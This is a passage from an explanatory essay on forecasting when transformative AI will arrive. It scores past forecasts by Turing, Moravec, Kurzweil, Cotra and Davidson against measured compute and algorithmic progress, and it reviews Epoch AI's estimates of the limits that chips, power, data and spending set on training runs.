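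Even a well-chosen threshold depends on whose time the forecaster counts. When METR compared workers on tasks from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a forecaster bases the threshold on the speed of experienced staff but the current horizon on outsiders' times, the forecast leaves out two to four doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the forecast date is about 9 to 17 months too early. The date also depends on the required success rate. In METR's 2025 data, the horizon at 80% reliability was about a fifth as long as at 50%, so a company that needs its automated coder to succeed 80% of the time would wait roughly another nine months.

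## How have past forecasts turned out, and which inputs were wrong?

Since 1950, forecasters have estimated what a thinking machine would need, so some of their dates have passed. They predicted that hardware of a certain power would exist by a certain year and that this hardware would be enough for a thinking machine, and either prediction could be wrong on its own.

### Three early forecasts

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He based the storage figure partly on estimates of the brain's capacity,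 which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower estimates and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. He also thought that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already.

A home computer in 2000 had about as much memory as Turing expected (10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes), but no program of the time played the imitation game to his standard. Developers got there about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When the researchers told the models to play a character, the judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. That version of Llama has 405 billion parameters, which at the usual 16 binary digits each fill 6,500 times the storage Turing expected,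 though a smaller model might pass too. His guess about speed was much further off. Llama performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token, so a 1950 machine running at roughly a thousand operations a second would need about 25 years to produce one token.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky says they did so in 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already run the standard benchmark at about 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002. At the growth rates of the time, a brain estimate a thousand times too low would have made Moravec's forecast only about ten years too early. Supercomputers passed that higher threshold of 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, but human-level AI still didn't follow.

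One reason is that Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but not to train one. Another is that researchers didn't yet know what to do with the hardware. AlexNet, the network whose success at recognising photographs set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The Earth Simulator, running at full speed, could have performed that many operations in four hours in 2002. But nobody had yet collected the labelled photographs or shown that such a large network would work. This fits Shulman's view that ideas follow hardware, in this case about a decade later.

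Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, nevertheless calls Moravec's forecast impressive. He reads the forecast as a range of 2010 to 2020 and compares it with the ordinary opinion of 1988, that human-level AI was too remote to think about. Karnofsky's own median at the time of writing was around 2060, and if AI arrives by then, Moravec was closer than most people. This is a fair comparison of attitudes, but it only compares one forecast with another, and by Moravec's own dates, his inference from hardware to intelligence failed.

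The inventor Ray Kurzweil had almost the opposite problem. In 2001 he calculated that matching a brain takes 2 × 10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. That year Nvidia's RTX 4090, the leading graphics card for home computers, listed at $1,600 and performed about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at the low precision that suits neural networks. Per dollar, this is about a hundred times short of his forecast, or 11 years late if hardware improves by 1.5x a year. Yet Kurzweil also bet in 2002 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and that now looks quite likely, although the five-minute results don't settle the bet because its rules require two-hour interviews. The models that do well in Turing tests run on servers that cost far more than $1,000.

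Yudkowsky sees a simpler pattern, which he credits to the writer Charles Platt, in which every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. The novelist Vernor Vinge said "within thirty years" in 1993, and Cotra's 2020 report pointed to about 2050. Karnofsky doubts that the pattern is so regular. He looked at past forecasts collected by Barnett and thinks a line fitted to them would differ considerably from thirty years. He adds that people who accepted Cotra's framework ended up with medians from under 15 years to 40. Even if Platt was right, his rule doesn't show which part of a calculation is wrong, so one has to check the inputs separately.

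### Scoring the models of 2020 and 2023

Most of the dates covered by Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts are still in the future, but we can partly score the forecasts using five years of data on supply. John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model in 2025. Astral Codex Ten extended it to Cotra's report in February 2026, using measurements from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
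|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The 2.8x is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centers. They left out the growing length of training runs, which made their figure for physical computation somewhat too low. On a logarithmic scale, their error on algorithms makes up about three quarters of the total error.

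Astral Codex Ten puts the gap between the models of 2020 and Cotra's requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate of 3.6x a year, developers would close it in almost 22 years, around 2042, while at 10.7x a year they would close it in less than 12, around 2032. Cotra's published median was later than both dates because she expected growth in spending to slow.

Crox himself gives a larger gap, 12x a year against an expected 2.5x. To get 12x, he multiplies the 3x for algorithms by growth of at least 4x in training computation, whereas Astral Codex Ten's 10.7x combines separate figures for spending, prices and the length of runs. His 2.5x comes from the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which the world economy grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing by 19%, and the share of computing used to train AI by about 55%. Together these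 give 1.9x, which better software multiplies by roughly 1.2x, and slow gains in hardware account for the rest. Crox is therefore comparing against a particular version of Davidson's model before AI begins to speed up research, while Astral Codex Ten compares against a summary of both forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it contains the measured growth rates. But Crox's rerun also changed the requirement, and the two changes had separate effects:

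| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for growth to slow and built three scenarios, with full automation in 2026, around 2028 and around 2035. His mean estimate was 2030.

The new growth rates rest on measurements, but the new requirement depends much more on judgement. Crox estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 represented about 10^27 effective FLOP and assumed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He kept Davidson's assumption that six orders of magnitude separate 1% automation from 100%. Together, these assumptions lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. If it is 1% and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the requirement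 rises to 10^35 FLOP. Correcting the known errors in the supply estimates moves Davidson's date by five or six years, and the rest of the shift to 2030 depends on a new guess about the requirement.

### What other forecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Several questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Cotra's.

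| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computing cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

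By 2023, the superforecasters' predictions in the first and third rows had already proved wrong. Cotra's prediction for FLOP per dollar was wrong too, though by less. Her $1 billion forecast was too high but much closer. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 cost about half a billion dollars. The superforecasters had the advantage of making their predictions two years after Cotra's report, for a date one year earlier than hers. Many of them applied a modest multiplier to the current cost. Some started from outdated prices, so the future prices they predicted for computation had already been reached.

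Part of the gap on FLOP per dollar arises because the tournament asked about retail prices, and large companies pay two to three times less. Cotra had also mistakenly used retail prices in 2020. When she revised her figures in 2022, she allowed for these discounts, for a newer chip that was two to three times as powerful, and for developers keeping their chips busy half the time instead of a third. These corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 14. So even the current price of computation, which should be among the easiest inputs to estimate, was uncertain by about an order of magnitude.

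With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Most of the delay arises because they expected spending to grow more slowly and prices to fall more slowly. Using those numbers would have made the supply forecast less accurate. Their forecasts of algorithmic progress were more accurate, but the tournament asked only about image recognition, and Cotra had deliberately assumed slower progress for a harder and vaguer target.

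The superforecasters didn't accept Cotra's model. Their median forecast for the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their own inputs. Transformative AI was defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They also gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

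### Why the estimate for algorithms was too low

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained open-source image models from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required therefore fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, or by half about every 16 months.

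She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers can tune an image model directly against a benchmark, but they can't do this with a transformative model that doesn't exist, so its gains have to come from improvements made for other purposes. Transformative AI might also depend on progress in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement control. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of this adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

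The adjustment from 1.7x to about 1.3x explains roughly a third of her error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the underlying evidence. Hernandez and Brown had measured how quickly researchers reduced the compute needed to match a 2012 result, but by 2019 researchers had little reason to keep working on that result. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Work on the most advanced models is among the hard tasks.

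Some readers had singled out this input before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of evidence than Cotra, expected faster progress than she had assumed. Yudkowsky tested the halving rate against past results as part of an attack on the whole method, and that rate turned out to be the least accurate input.

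### How fast do algorithms improve?

The measured 3x a year is also uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a model to more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to predict text with a fixed accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

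For image recognition, Genewein and colleagues also give 3x a year, citing Hernandez and Brown and a later analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu. But Hernandez and Brown's result works out at 1.7x a year, while Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed halved about every nine months, which is 2.5x a year.

More recent estimates are higher and less certain. In December 2025, another group led by Ho put many benchmarks on a single scale, linking them through models that had been tested on more than one. This allows comparisons over a longer period, since a single benchmark can't distinguish between models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Their central estimate was about 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a similar approach and got 16x to 60x.

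Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the cost of reaching an existing level of ability falls. Once one company has trained an excellent model, others can train smaller models on its answers and come close to its performance at a fraction of the cost. This doesn't reduce the cost of training the first model of its kind, which is what forecasters of transformative AI need to estimate.

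The estimate also depends on how much computation a model uses after training. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. A researcher who counted only training computation would attribute these gains to more efficient training.

A more fundamental difficulty is that the gain from a new method may depend on the size of the training run. Suppose that with computation C, the old method has a loss of a/C^α above the minimum and the new method has b/C^β. To match the new method, the old one needs more computation by a factor of

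(a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1).

If α and β are equal, this factor is a constant, such as 10x, and multiplying computation by algorithmic efficiency makes sense. If β is larger, the factor grows with C. For example, with made-up values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, it grows as C^0.2, so it is a hundred times as large for a run of 10^25 FLOP as for an experiment of 10^15 FLOP, even though the methods are the same.

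Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5x a year. Removing important innovations one at a time from small models accounted for less than a factor of 10, and innovations documented elsewhere added less than another factor of 10. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computation. Extrapolating this trend to larger models allowed them to explain a total gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the change of architecture.

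For small models, progress over those 11 years was less than a factor of 100, or at most about 1.5x a year. This isn't far from the 1.3x that Cotra assumed, so much of her error may come from the difference between small and large models. The result also conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that recent gains came mainly from many incremental changes. If one change of architecture produced most of the gains, a smooth annual rate poorly describes how they arose.

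The finding also affects forecasts made with the formula A × I × F > T, which treats algorithms and physical computation as separate factors. If part of the gain from algorithms appears only when training runs grow, a slowdown in spending or chip production would reduce both factors.

### Could old methods have matched new results?

Yudkowsky worked out two examples from Cotra's halving rate, in addition to his general figure of 50 times for 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a language model built without the transformer or any technique from after 2017 would have needed about twice as much computation to match GPT-2. Researchers using only the methods of 2006 would have needed 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, to reach professional level at Go.

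With progress at 3x a year, the implied factors are much larger, at 9 for the two years before GPT-2 and about 59,000 for the ten years before AlphaGo. This makes the claims less absurd than the ones Yudkowsky attacked, but the Go example remains doubtful. The strongest programs before AlphaGo used search methods descended from those of 2006, and after a decade of improvements they still played only at the level of strong amateurs.

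Gundlach and colleagues' comparison comes close to testing the GPT-2 example, and its results partly support both sides. LSTMs kept improving with more computation, so the old method was still of some use at larger scales. But they improved more slowly than transformers, so there is no single exchange rate between years of research and units of computation that holds at every scale, and Cotra's model needs one.

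Yudkowsky also predicted that in 2040 somebody would look back and find that AI had developed on trend since 2020, and that nobody could say in advance which trend they would pick. The range of estimates for algorithms partly supports this, since a reviewer could judge the same forecast differently by choosing 1.7x, 3x or 6x. Still, Cotra named her inputs in advance, so anyone could see which one was wrong. Her estimates for spending and the price of computation were close.

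### Did scaling continue, and did GPT stall?

Cotra's approach works only if AI keeps improving fairly smoothly as effective compute grows. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has mostly happened. The post describes two bends in the data, one in the growth of training runs around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and one in the length of tasks that AI can complete, around 2024. The post says neither seems to be the kind of paradigm shift that would make measurements of effective compute meaningless.

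Yudkowsky expected such a shift at some point, but the years since 2021 are only weak evidence against him. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from Astral Codex Ten, estimates the wait for one with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Deep learning has lasted sixteen years so far by the post's count. In 2021, after eleven years, the same rule would have given it a 69% chance of lasting five more without an equally revolutionary successor, so its survival should not surprise either side.

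His guess that GPT would stall is easier to examine. In 2021, before GPT-4 existed, he expected a brain-sized version to behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Nobody has tested exactly that, and no developer has announced a model with the 3 × 10^14 parameters that Cotra assigned to a brain.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that after GPT-4, companies got diminishing returns from making models and training runs larger. For a while, the evidence seemed to support him, including METR's original measurements. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had one of about nine minutes.

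Newport describes how companies then turned to post-training, which refines a model that has already learned to predict text. One form is reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model problems, checks its answers and strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Developers also gave models more computation at inference, so that they could work through a problem before answering. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours a year later. Newport thought the new gains were narrower than the old ones, and METR's tasks come mainly from software, where answers are easy to check. But a system that completes day-long programming tasks is much better than GPT-4.

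Yudkowsky's guess was wrong as a forecast of what developers could achieve with GPT-like systems, but it might still be right about larger models trained only to predict text with 2021 methods. Karnofsky's looser claim about something "not too far off" from GPT has held up better, since the leading systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, with new training tasks and more computation before answering. His claim was also harder to refute because he didn't specify how far off would be too far.

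Astral Codex Ten also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI earlier than Cotra did. He reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce it, researchers would find a faster method first. The argument was sound, but his timing is hard to score because he published almost no dates apart from an even-odds bet on 2030, which *Biological Anchors* describes as not entirely serious.

### The untested part

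So far, we can test only the supply estimates in past forecasts, because nobody has built transformative AI and observed what it requires. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra's anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but the remaining distance is only an impression.

The passage of time does provide a weak test. If developers have already exceeded one of the proposed requirements without producing transformative AI, that requirement was probably too low. To check this, one has to convert the largest recent training run into the methods of 2020, the reference year for Cotra's anchors. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Five years of algorithmic progress then give very different results at different rates:

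| Algorithmic progress per year | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Highest of Cotra's medians passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2 × 10^27 | none |
| 3x | 10^29 | lifetime (10^28) |
| 6x | 4 × 10^30 | lifetime (10^28) |
| 16x | 5 × 10^32 | short horizon (10^31) |
| 60x | 4 × 10^35 | medium horizon (3 × 10^34) |

If algorithmic progress is 3x, developers have passed only the median of the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 5%. At 60x, they would already have passed the hypothesis she considered most likely. A reader who accepts both her requirement and the highest estimates of algorithmic progress therefore has to explain why AI hasn't yet transformed the economy. The most likely explanation is that catch-up progress overstates the gains for the largest models, but her requirement could also be too low. Her requirement is hard to test because uncertainty about algorithmic progress leaves it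 unclear how much effective compute developers have already used.

Astral Codex Ten considers Cotra's short-horizon anchor ruled out because AI can already complete tasks that take people seconds and is now working through those that take hours. This confuses METR's time horizon, which concerns how long tasks take people, with Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. Today's models learned mostly by predicting one token at a time, and some can complete tasks that take a person all day. That is evidence that short-horizon training can produce more capable models than Cotra expected in 2020. It doesn't establish that such training is enough for transformative AI, particularly as developers have since added reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

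### If the estimate was a bound

As a central estimate, Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks too late to many forecasters, though only the arrival of transformative AI could prove it. Astral Codex Ten puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s and attributes the gap from Cotra's median mainly to one bad input. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky recommends treating the median as a soft upper bound, which is a weaker claim. Arrival in 2032 would be consistent with that reading, and faster progress in algorithms is one way developers could get there before 2050.

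Reading the 2050 median as an upper bound answers the criticism that the report was twenty years out, but it also makes the report less useful. An upper bound of 2050 gives no reason to doubt 2030, so anyone who used the report to justify ignoring the next ten years was misusing it. Cotra herself encouraged people to treat 2050 as more than a bound when she called her results a rough central estimate. She also published a probability for each year, including a chance of only about 8% that enough computation would be available by 2030. That figure came from growth rates that have since proved too low, and calling the median a bound doesn't correct it.

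Only a late arrival of transformative AI can refute an upper bound on the compute it needs. If effective compute keeps growing by 10x a year from the 10^29 FLOP in the 3x row, it will pass the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP around 2031. If AI still isn't transformative some years after that, the bound will start to look wrong. The evidence would be weak at first, because Cotra put nearly half of her probability above that point. It would count only if somebody had used that much compute to train a model of the kind she described.

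## Are chips, power, data and money easier to forecast than the requirement?

Effective compute will pass Cotra's medium-horizon median around 2031 only if developers can keep finding chips, electricity, data and money at the recent pace. Forecasters have far more evidence about these inputs than about the requirement, because the factories and power stations already exist and their owners announce expansion plans. The most detailed forecast is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study of the largest training run one developer could carry out by the end of the decade.

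### Four ceilings

The study considers four possible limits and estimates the largest training run that each would allow. A run has to stay within all of them, so

largest feasible run = min(power, chips, data, latency).

| Limit | What one developer could use by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
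| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A gigawatt can power about a million American homes. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the study came out. Taking all four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and matches growth of 4x a year. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. The study covers only what is technically possible, not whether anyone will pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the hardware.

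The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But the study's forecast was for chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, for a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and for training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the run would take about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

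To see whether a developer could get that much, the study projected total US data center capacity and subtracted uses other than AI. Capacity was about 40 gigawatts and would reach 90 by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, or about 8 gigawatts. The subtraction magnifies errors in the total. If capacity grew 12% a year instead of 15%, it would reach 79 gigawatts and leave only 19 for AI.

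The chip forecast depends mainly on the production of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. The study projected that the number of processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year, based on suppliers' plans for both steps.

Data is the most uncertain of the four. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web has about 500 trillion. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for balancing model size and data, 30 times as much text allows 900 times as much computation. Images and video could allow another factor of ten, depending on how many tokens of text an image is worth, but guesses in the study range from 2 to 290. The study excludes text written by AI models, which might remove the limit altogether while roughly doubling the computation required.

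Latency limits training speed. A model has to finish learning from one batch of data before it starts the next, and making the batches bigger eventually stops helping. Larger models trained on more data therefore need more steps, and sending signals between chips delays each step slightly.

### What 2025 and 2026 have shown

The chip forecast has done well so far. The study also assumed that new chips would become 44% more powerful each year, so its forecast for processor numbers implies that the computing power produced would grow by 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 2.5x a year in new capacity since 2024. The world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, and customers had received about 15 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped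 Google TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is about as many H100s as Nvidia was expected to ship in all of 2024.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach 100 million. If it grows 2.5x a year, it would reach that level around the end of 2027.

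Power has grown faster than the 2024 study expected. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the capacity of AI data centers worldwide at 29.6 gigawatts. If half of that is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in a later analysis, the country already has about 15 gigawatts for AI. The 2024 study started from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and projected growth of 47% a year, which gives 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Some of the difference may arise because some counts include cooling and others don't, but including it adds at most 50%.

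Individual sites are growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 946 megawatts in September 2026. At that rate, one site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

The forecast for data has not become more certain. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data that the models generate. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted online, predicts that natural text will run out towards the end of the decade. It cites signs that current training in reasoning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. If so, generated data would be a poor substitute for natural text.

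### Plans, commitments and built capacity

Spending plans have changed within months. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. OpenAI's projected spending on computation through 2030 rose from about $600 billion to $750 billion and then $856 billion in successive press reports.

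OpenAI's figure rose by 43%, which is a lot of money but would barely change a forecast. Even if the largest training run also grew by 43%, that would equal only about three months of growth at 4x a year.

Companies can also cut their plans. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors, so their plans would depend more on the confidence of lenders and investors. A case study of Anthropic in the same collection concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

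A commitment, such as a signed contract, is firmer than a plan but can still fall through. In 2024, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities were trying to hold it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying. Built capacity means chips that are installed and running. Epoch AI tracks construction with satellite images, permits and company statements. Its June 2026 data on the largest sites separate what it had observed from what it expected:

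| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | observed |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | observed |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | observed |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | expected |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | expected |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | expected |

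By November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest, as expected. The forecast for Hyperion is much less certain, because the site had no working chips in April 2026 and Epoch AI expected none before December. OpenAI's Stargate project also has a gap between planned and built capacity. Its site in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, but six other American sites had none when Epoch AI last checked them between February and April.

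### Where the computation goes

Even a perfect forecast of chips wouldn't give the size of the largest training run. Suppose Meta ran all of Prometheus at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, which are ordinary values for a large run. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent,

760,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

This is about five times the compute used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in July 2026, a year after its release. If training compute had grown 4x a year from the largest runs of 2024, the largest run would have reached about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by then. The largest known run was therefore behind the 2024 forecast, even though the supply of chips was ahead of it.

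One reason is that developers use most of their chips for things other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports, based on press accounts, that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each take about a third of the power across the industry.

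The 2024 study assumed a much larger share. It gave one training run 26% of the total supply, on the assumption that the largest company would hold a third of the supply and put 80% of that into the run. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computation in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they had equal shares and each used a third of its computation for training, each would have put about 2% to 3% of the world total into training, roughly a tenth of what the study assumed. At growth of 4x a year, a tenfold reduction delays a forecast by about 20 months. Google probably has a larger share than any of the three, and any company can move chips from experiments to training, so this correction applies to what developers do now and doesn't lower the maximum they could put into one run.

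Developers may also decide that a larger run isn't worth it. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though the company had more chips by then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that developers need experiments to be sure of their methods before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet it wasn't clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. So a forecaster who projects the number of chips also has to predict how researchers will choose to use them, which depends on the same uncertain progress in methods as the requirement.

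### A forecast that is hard to score

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. "Notable" models are those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best at something.

The method has three steps:

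1. Project the largest run each year from investment, the computation a dollar buys and the length of training.
2. Project how many notable models developers will release, and how those models will be spread out below the largest one.
3. Draw models at random from that distribution and count those above the threshold.

For 2027, a conservative scenario gives about 10 models and an aggressive one about 80. At this range, the result depends heavily on how many developers stay within a factor of ten of the leader. The 2030 scenarios put that number between 3 and 56 models a year.

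*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts instead from the total stock of computation and divides it among models. Its 90% interval for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 45 to 148. The other projection, of 80 models by the start of that year, is compatible with this range. The agreement is only weak support for either projection, since both rely on Epoch AI's records of notable models.

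Epoch AI's list of the largest models, which runs to the middle of 2025, includes two with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three, which looks low compared with a projection of 10 by the start of 2026. But the list ends half a year before that date, so we can't use it to judge that forecast, let alone the one for 2027.

The bigger problem is that the developers of the leading closed models no longer publish how much computation they used. Where details are missing, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training computation from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known computation, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model estimated at exactly 10^26 FLOP could easily belong on either side of the line. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, because they use extra computation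 at inference. The list gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The count also depends on what Epoch AI treats as a separate model. It counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. As developers put more effort into further training, they can release many better models without adding to the count. A low count in 2027 could therefore mean that developers had less computation than expected, used it differently or did not disclose it.

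The same difficulty affects the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question about whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. On the figures above, Prometheus could do it in under six weeks, but forecasters also have to predict whether the public will find out.

### One, three and ten years

Forecasts of built capacity one year ahead are quite reliable because construction takes time, and spending more can't add much within the year to what is already being built. Most of the large sites that will open within a year are already visible from the air. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. A new electrical transformer can take up to two years to arrive, a connection to the US grid takes about five years, and a transmission line takes about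 ten.

These delays limit how far capacity can exceed forecasts, but not how far it can fall short. A company can cancel an order in a day. An accident or a war could also interrupt the supply, since one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

Knowledge of factories can also correct a misleading trend. In 2023, the computing capacity added each year was growing by about 6x a year. Growth then fell to 2.5x, so extending the 2023 rate for three years would have overestimated the capacity added in the third year by a factor of about 14. The 2024 study, which looked at packaging and memory plants, gave a range that included the true rate.

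Small differences in growth compound, however. That study implies growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year, so the high estimate is 1.5 times the low one after one year, 3.6 times after three years and about 75 times after ten. Three years is also longer than it takes to build a data center, so a three-year forecast depends partly on sites that nobody has yet decided to build. Faster construction makes forecasting harder, because existing projects then determine the outcome for a shorter period.

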